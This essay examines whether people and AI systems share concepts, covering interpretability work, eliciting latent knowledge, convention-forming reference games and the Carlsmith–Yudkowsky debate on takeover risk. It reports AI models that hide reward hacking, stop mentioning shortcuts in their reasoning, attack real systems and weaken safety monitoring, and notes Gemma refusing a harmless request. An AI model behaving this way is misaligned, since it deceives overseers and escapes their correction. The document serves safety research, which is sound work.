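The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. A word saves people from repeating a long description, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They accept that a long description might be enough for any single concept.

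Using a new word for a model's concept also helps people avoid assuming too much about it. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give such a unit a new name, because "sentiment" suggests that it follows the human concept even in cases nobody has checked. Pessimists about shared concepts have the same worry about using the word "safe" for a concept that an AI system has learned.

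A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. To train a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add it to the model's vocabulary with a new embedding. They write prompts that contain the word, and pair each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the new embedding so that the model comes to favour the preferred kind of response when a prompt contains the word. Everything else in the model is frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt leaves the word out.

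They tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. Two of their new words conveyed human concepts to the model. The first replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Ordinary Gemma never met these length limits, but with the new word it met them much more often. The second was used to request variety. In a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9, ordinary Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding a random target in 100 guesses, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after just ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

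Only one word conveyed a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the researchers used the highest-scoring as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected response. The word therefore meant "good" by Gemma's own standard. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested as "extremely good" in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good". When asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients.

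The difference in scores is modest, and people still have to work out what the word means by reading the responses. Until they do, the word is hardly more informative than Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". But one clue is that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, which might surprise someone who assumed it shared their idea of a good response.

### Asking a system what it knows

A fluent translation is of little use if it leaves out what the system knows. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in 2021 and named it eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, a thief might steal a diamond from a vault and fool the camera. An AI system that predicted everything that happened in the vault might know about the theft while the people watching the screen did not.

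Suppose a system predicts very accurately what will come out of each water treatment plant. Engineers train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal states and answer questions such as whether the water is safe to drink. They can check its answers only when they think they know the truth.

Two different kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A translator would work out what the system's internal states imply about the water. An imitator would work out what the engineers would believe if they saw the plans and the test results, and report that. Their answers agree whenever the engineers are right. But if the water passes all 22 tests and still contains a harmful compound that only the system can detect, the translator warns the engineers, while the imitator tells them the water is safe.

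Training may even favour the imitator. If the engineers have mislabelled ten of their 1,000 training cases, an imitator can match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990. Correcting the labels would help, but engineers can't do that for a danger nobody has discovered.

Natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem, because the main stage of their training uses no human answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbaliser might report honestly even when the model would not, because training rewards it for conveying as much of the model's internal state as it can. They looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In ten of 16 evaluations, the verbaliser's descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Nobody can check directly what the model believed,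 but more realistic versions of the tests produced the same number of signs or fewer, as expected if the descriptions tracked real suspicion.

They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score a model's answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was that the programs gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder could discover the model's hidden motive without seeing the training data. A sparse autoencoder had an entry for chocolate in recipes, but none that revealed the idea behind all the flaws.

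This is good evidence that the method can reveal hidden knowledge. But the model had learned its secret from documents in English, so the secret was easy to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. The verbaliser's training also starts from one language model's guesses about what another is thinking, which is uncomfortably close to what the imitator does.

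### When written reasoning stops being informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than decoding internal states, but it is less reliable than it looks. Pierucci and colleagues describe incidents in which a faulty test set-up let Claude models reach real computer systems after they had been told they were in a simulation. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite substantial evidence that they were real. Yet making it clearer that they were real did not reliably stop the model from attacking. Anthropic, which investigated the incidents, cautioned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

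Training can make written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

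If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 126 by the end, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

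The reporter in the water example could go wrong in the same way. If engineers penalised it for mentioning any danger they couldn't confirm, they would discourage false alarms but also teach it not to report the compound.

Language can drift without any such penalty. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents learned to communicate in human language and were then trained only to succeed at a task. Their messages remained useful to each other but moved away from ordinary human usage. Two water-treatment systems trained together this way might keep using the word "clean" after it had stopped meaning what the engineers thought it meant.

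## How much agreement cooperation needs

People also use the same words for somewhat different concepts, and they still run waterworks together. How they do it gives some idea of how much agreement a person and an AI system would need to cooperate.

### How far people's concepts differ

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten common animals or ten American politicians. Each person was given one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions about which of two others was more like it, for example a whale or a penguin. Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

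The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar answers, using a method that adds a group only when inconsistent answering can't explain the differences. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was about 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians.

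When asked how many others would agree with an answer, people typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Most people who gave very rare answers thought they were in the majority.

The questions measured which similarities people notice, not which birds they call penguins, so people in different groups could probably still all point to the penguin in a zoo. In a second experiment, most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers but disagreed about whether seals are graceful, which rarely matters when people talk about seals. Similar differences matter more for a word like "safe", because what people count as safe depends on how much weight they give to different risks.

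Marti and colleagues also cite the linguist William Labov, who found in 1973 that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagree more about unusual cases than typical ones. So people's concepts, too, can match well on familiar cases and less well on unusual ones. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts.

### Naming odd shapes

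Psychologists use reference games to study how people reach a working agreement. In a classic version from 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave two people the same twelve tangrams, which are hard-to-describe figures made of simple geometric shapes. One person, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the right order.

*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed an online version with 83 pairs, compared with eight in the original. The computer highlighted one figure for the director, who described it in a chat box. The matcher could ask questions before clicking on a figure, and both players then saw whether the choice was right. Each figure came up once per round for six rounds.

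In the first round, matchers chose the wrong figure a little over a fifth of the time. By the last round, most pairs made almost no mistakes, though the researchers excluded eight pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing. Three quarters of the matchers sent at least one message in the first round, but only 4% did in the last. The directors' descriptions became much shorter, especially after the matcher chose correctly. In a similar game from the 1960s, a long description of an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand shrank to "martini".

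Each pair settled on its own labels, which became more stable within the pair and more different from those of other pairs. A word was more likely to survive if the director had at first used it for only one figure. Earlier experiments had shown that such labels don't carry over to a new partner. The players could therefore start with different concepts, as long as they had enough in common to make a reasonable first guess and got feedback when the guess was wrong.

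*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups ended up with surprisingly similar categories, although their members' associations varied a good deal. Teams of content moderators judging controversial pictures showed the same pattern, so the convergence isn't limited to neutral subjects. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute it partly to weak biases that people share, and machines may not have the same ones.

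The agreement these games produce is also narrow. Players can use "martini" to pick out one of twelve figures without agreeing on whether a thirteenth would count as a martini. Every mistake shows up immediately and does no harm.

### Language models as partners

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one player is a language model. Pairs of two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5 played five rounds with ten tangrams, taking turns as director.

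| Pair | Correct in the first round | Correct in the last round | Words per description in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | About 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

GPT-5 could form conventions, since two copies of it ended up more accurate than two people. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 improved much less. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to describe their geometry. When GPT-5 was directing a person, it was no more likely to reuse its earlier wording if the person had understood that wording than if they hadn't.

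In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its partners now thought it was human 59% of the time, no different from guessing, and the descriptions were about as short as those of human pairs. But the mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, as well as talk in similar ways. This supports the pessimists' worry that familiar language can hide a mismatch, although here the mismatch was visible in the pairs' lower accuracy.

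The results may not hold for newer models, and training can help. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that process pictures and text were nearly as good as people at understanding descriptions but had trouble shortening their own. It reports that further training on ordinary human conversations made language models much better at forming conventions, even though the training didn't include the game. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) instead trained models on simulated games between models to make them both understandable and brief. According to Jones and colleagues, these models formed conventions with human listeners, although the model always gave the descriptions.

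Cooperation doesn't always require a shared convention. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that agents based on language models can succeed at a reference game without agreeing on labels with a particular partner. A speaker can instead give a full description every time, which is tedious but works if the listener can follow it.

### Carlsmith's case for tolerating strange concepts

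Reference games are among the safest forms of cooperation. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith considers the opposite extreme: powerful AI systems with strange motives and opportunities to do serious harm. He responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training gives AI systems alien drives that happened to earn high ratings. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligent systems this way, the systems will take over and create a world that is nearly worthless to people.

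Carlsmith thinks the claim about alien drives is plausible. He also accepts that a system optimising hard enough for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a future roughly worthless by human standards. But he takes this as a reason not to build what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people would trust to shape the whole future and that would not accept correction. Carlsmith would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or resist shutdown. He argues that such systems could be safe with concepts much less human than a sovereign AI would need.

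His argument depends on a distinction between motives about actions and motives about long-term outcomes. A system that wanted as few lies as possible in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, whereas a system that objected to lying as an action would refuse to lie now, even if it knew that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. The second system would use honesty as a filter, discarding dishonest options and choosing among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable. Its concept of honesty would have to classify the available options well enough, but wouldn't have to stay accurate in the extreme cases that such a search could turn up.

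To show that some variation is harmless, Carlsmith imagines two honest people, Bob and Sally, who would apply the word "honest" differently in some bizarre cases but agree in nearly all everyday ones. If we trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, the difference between their concepts makes us a little less sure about Bob, but it isn't a good reason to expect him to lie.

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with image classifiers. Adversarial examples show that classifiers don't recognise cats quite as people do, but they can still be reliable enough to use, even on photographs unlike their training data. Recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most catlike picture possible, and Carlsmith thinks that refusing dangerous actions is more like recognising a cat. This is only partly reassuring, because image classifiers can also rely on the wrong features,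 as the skin-cancer network did with surgical ink.

A system's behaviour also only has to be right on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a real opportunity to do something catastrophic. People can reduce the number of these inputs by limiting what the system can do. A system that would like more power may still not try to seize it if the attempt would probably fail or would involve actions it strongly objects to. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares too readily assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the system.

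In a later talk, Carlsmith recommends testing each system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before giving it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know a computer emulation of a human brain before trusting it with an important job. It would be foolish to give the emulation an experimental intelligence drug just as it started work, because the tests would have been done on a different mind.

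He concedes that alien motives make a system's behaviour harder to predict. If a system classified cats just as people do, people would have a good idea of which pictures would fool it. He also says that systems that might destroy the world must be radically more reliable than image classifiers. His argument doesn't remove the danger that a system will behave well in tests to mislead the testers. He thinks relying on superintelligent systems with alien motives would be extremely dangerous, and hopes that less powerful systems can help people find a better option.

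### Finding the gaps in a rule

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a very capable system will rarely stay within situations like those it was trained on. They argue that more intelligence brings more options, including ones the system invents, as people invented ice cream, so nearly every choice would be extreme by the standards of its training.

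They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose treating a town's water costs 200 − 2x, where x is the dose of a cheap additive, from 0 to 50. A dose of 5 might be harmless, but each extra unit saves the same amount, so if none of the town's safety limits mention the additive, the cheapest design uses the full dose of 50.

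If the town banned the additive, the cheapest remaining design might use a close chemical relative that the ban doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. When people add a penalty to rule out the option a system prefers, the system may next choose the most similar option that doesn't trigger the penalty.

When a system is searching for ways to reach a goal, has too many options for anyone to check, and lacks a complete account of what people value, banning one option is likely to lead it to a nearly identical one. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because there are only nine squares and none of the others is nearly the same. It is harder to ban poisons. *Nearest unblocked strategy* points out that "poisonous" is a single word for people, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. A few examples won't teach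 a system where the boundary lies. People exploit similar gaps when a new law forbids one profitable practice and they switch to another that barely complies.

Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem but points out that it doesn't depend on alien concepts. If there are enough ways to seize power, a system with a perfectly human concept of lying could look for one that involves no lies. The same is true of any rule that covers only some of the ways to do harm. But the problem shrinks if the rule covers more of them. A system that had people's full concept of harm, and refused to cause harm, would have no reason to look for a replacement poison. Sharing concepts therefore matters more when a system searches widely, even if it isn't enough to make the system safe.

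A listener at Carlsmith's talk objected that an image classifier doesn't search through options, so its reliability is weak evidence about a system that does. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a good reason to worry. He still thought that rejecting bad actions might be mainly classification, but said that a system pursuing a long-term goal would need rules that block enough of the neighbouring strategies. The rules would also need enough weight to keep the goal from overriding them, though too much may make the system too cautious to be useful.

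One reader of the essay doubted that training could make such rules a deep part of a system's motives. The reader expected the system's main planning to aim at results in the world, with the rules as an outer layer that a clever enough system would get around. The reader thought it would be better to make the system want to keep people in control.

Carlsmith is right that nobody has shown that slightly wrong rules about actions lead to disaster in the way that slightly wrong long-term goals might, but the safety of such rules under intense search is also unproven. In 2025 he hoped that future systems would follow instructions about as reliably as that year's chatbots. The agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in 2026 give reason to doubt that they will do so by default.

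### Reporting on water and redesigning the supply

How much people need to agree with a system depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose a town could use the filter-and-chlorine system either to report on its water quality or to redesign its whole water supply.

| | Reporting on water quality | Redesigning the supply |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | One plant's customers, until someone notices the error | The whole town, perhaps for decades |
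| Whether errors show | Soon, if a laboratory also tests the water | Perhaps only after years |
| Whether people can reverse them | Usually, by closing the plant | Only slowly and at great cost |
| How far the system goes beyond the familiar range | Not far, if the plants are of known types | Possibly very far, because it can invent designs |

If a laboratory tests every plant once a month, it will take about 15 days on average to discover arsenic that the system missed. Arsenic at the levels usually found in wells does its damage over years, so the delay matters little, and the town can work with the system without knowing which features it uses. Cholera can make people ill within days, so the town would need either much more frequent tests for it or a system that hardly ever missed it.

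Testing can also show how reliable the reports are. If the town checks 3,000 randomly chosen reports and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the system is wrong less than once in 1,000 reports. If the error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 correct reports in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this applies only to reports like the ones the town checked, so it is weak evidence of how reliable reports on a new kind of well would be.

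Reporting can become more dangerous even if the system doesn't change. If the town stops its laboratory tests to save money, it will no longer notice the system's errors. If builders get paid for any plant that the system rates as safe, they will search for the cheapest plant that passes, even though the system itself does no searching. If a thousand towns use the same system, they may all miss arsenic in the same kind of well. A thousand human inspectors would probably make more varied mistakes, although people can also all miss the same danger, as happened with the wells in Bangladesh.

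Redesigning the supply is harder to test, because the town will do it only once. Simulations help only if they include whatever might go wrong. The system also chooses among a great many designs, so even a small disagreement about what is safe can affect most of the designs it picks.

People who share a concept of safe water can still make water unsafe by mistake. In 2000, Washington, D.C. switched its disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine to reduce chlorine's harmful by-products. The switch reduced that danger but caused lead from old pipes to dissolve into the tap water, and most residents didn't find out until 2004. An AI system with a different concept of safety could make the same kind of mistake, and might also fail to recognize it as a mistake when people pointed it out.

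The town could make the redesign more like reporting. It could let the system propose designs and leave the decision to engineers, who could ask it to explain what it counts as "clean", as in an alignment game. It could build one small plant first and keep the old supply connected. *Nearest unblocked strategy* suggests limiting systems to options that people have approved, instead of banning the bad ones they have thought of. The town would then choose only from types of plant that engineers already understand. This would be much safer, but it would rule out any better design that nobody had thought of.

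None of this would protect the town from an unmeasured compound that takes twenty years to make people ill. The town would need a system that can detect the compound and understands what people mean by harm well enough to mention it without being asked.
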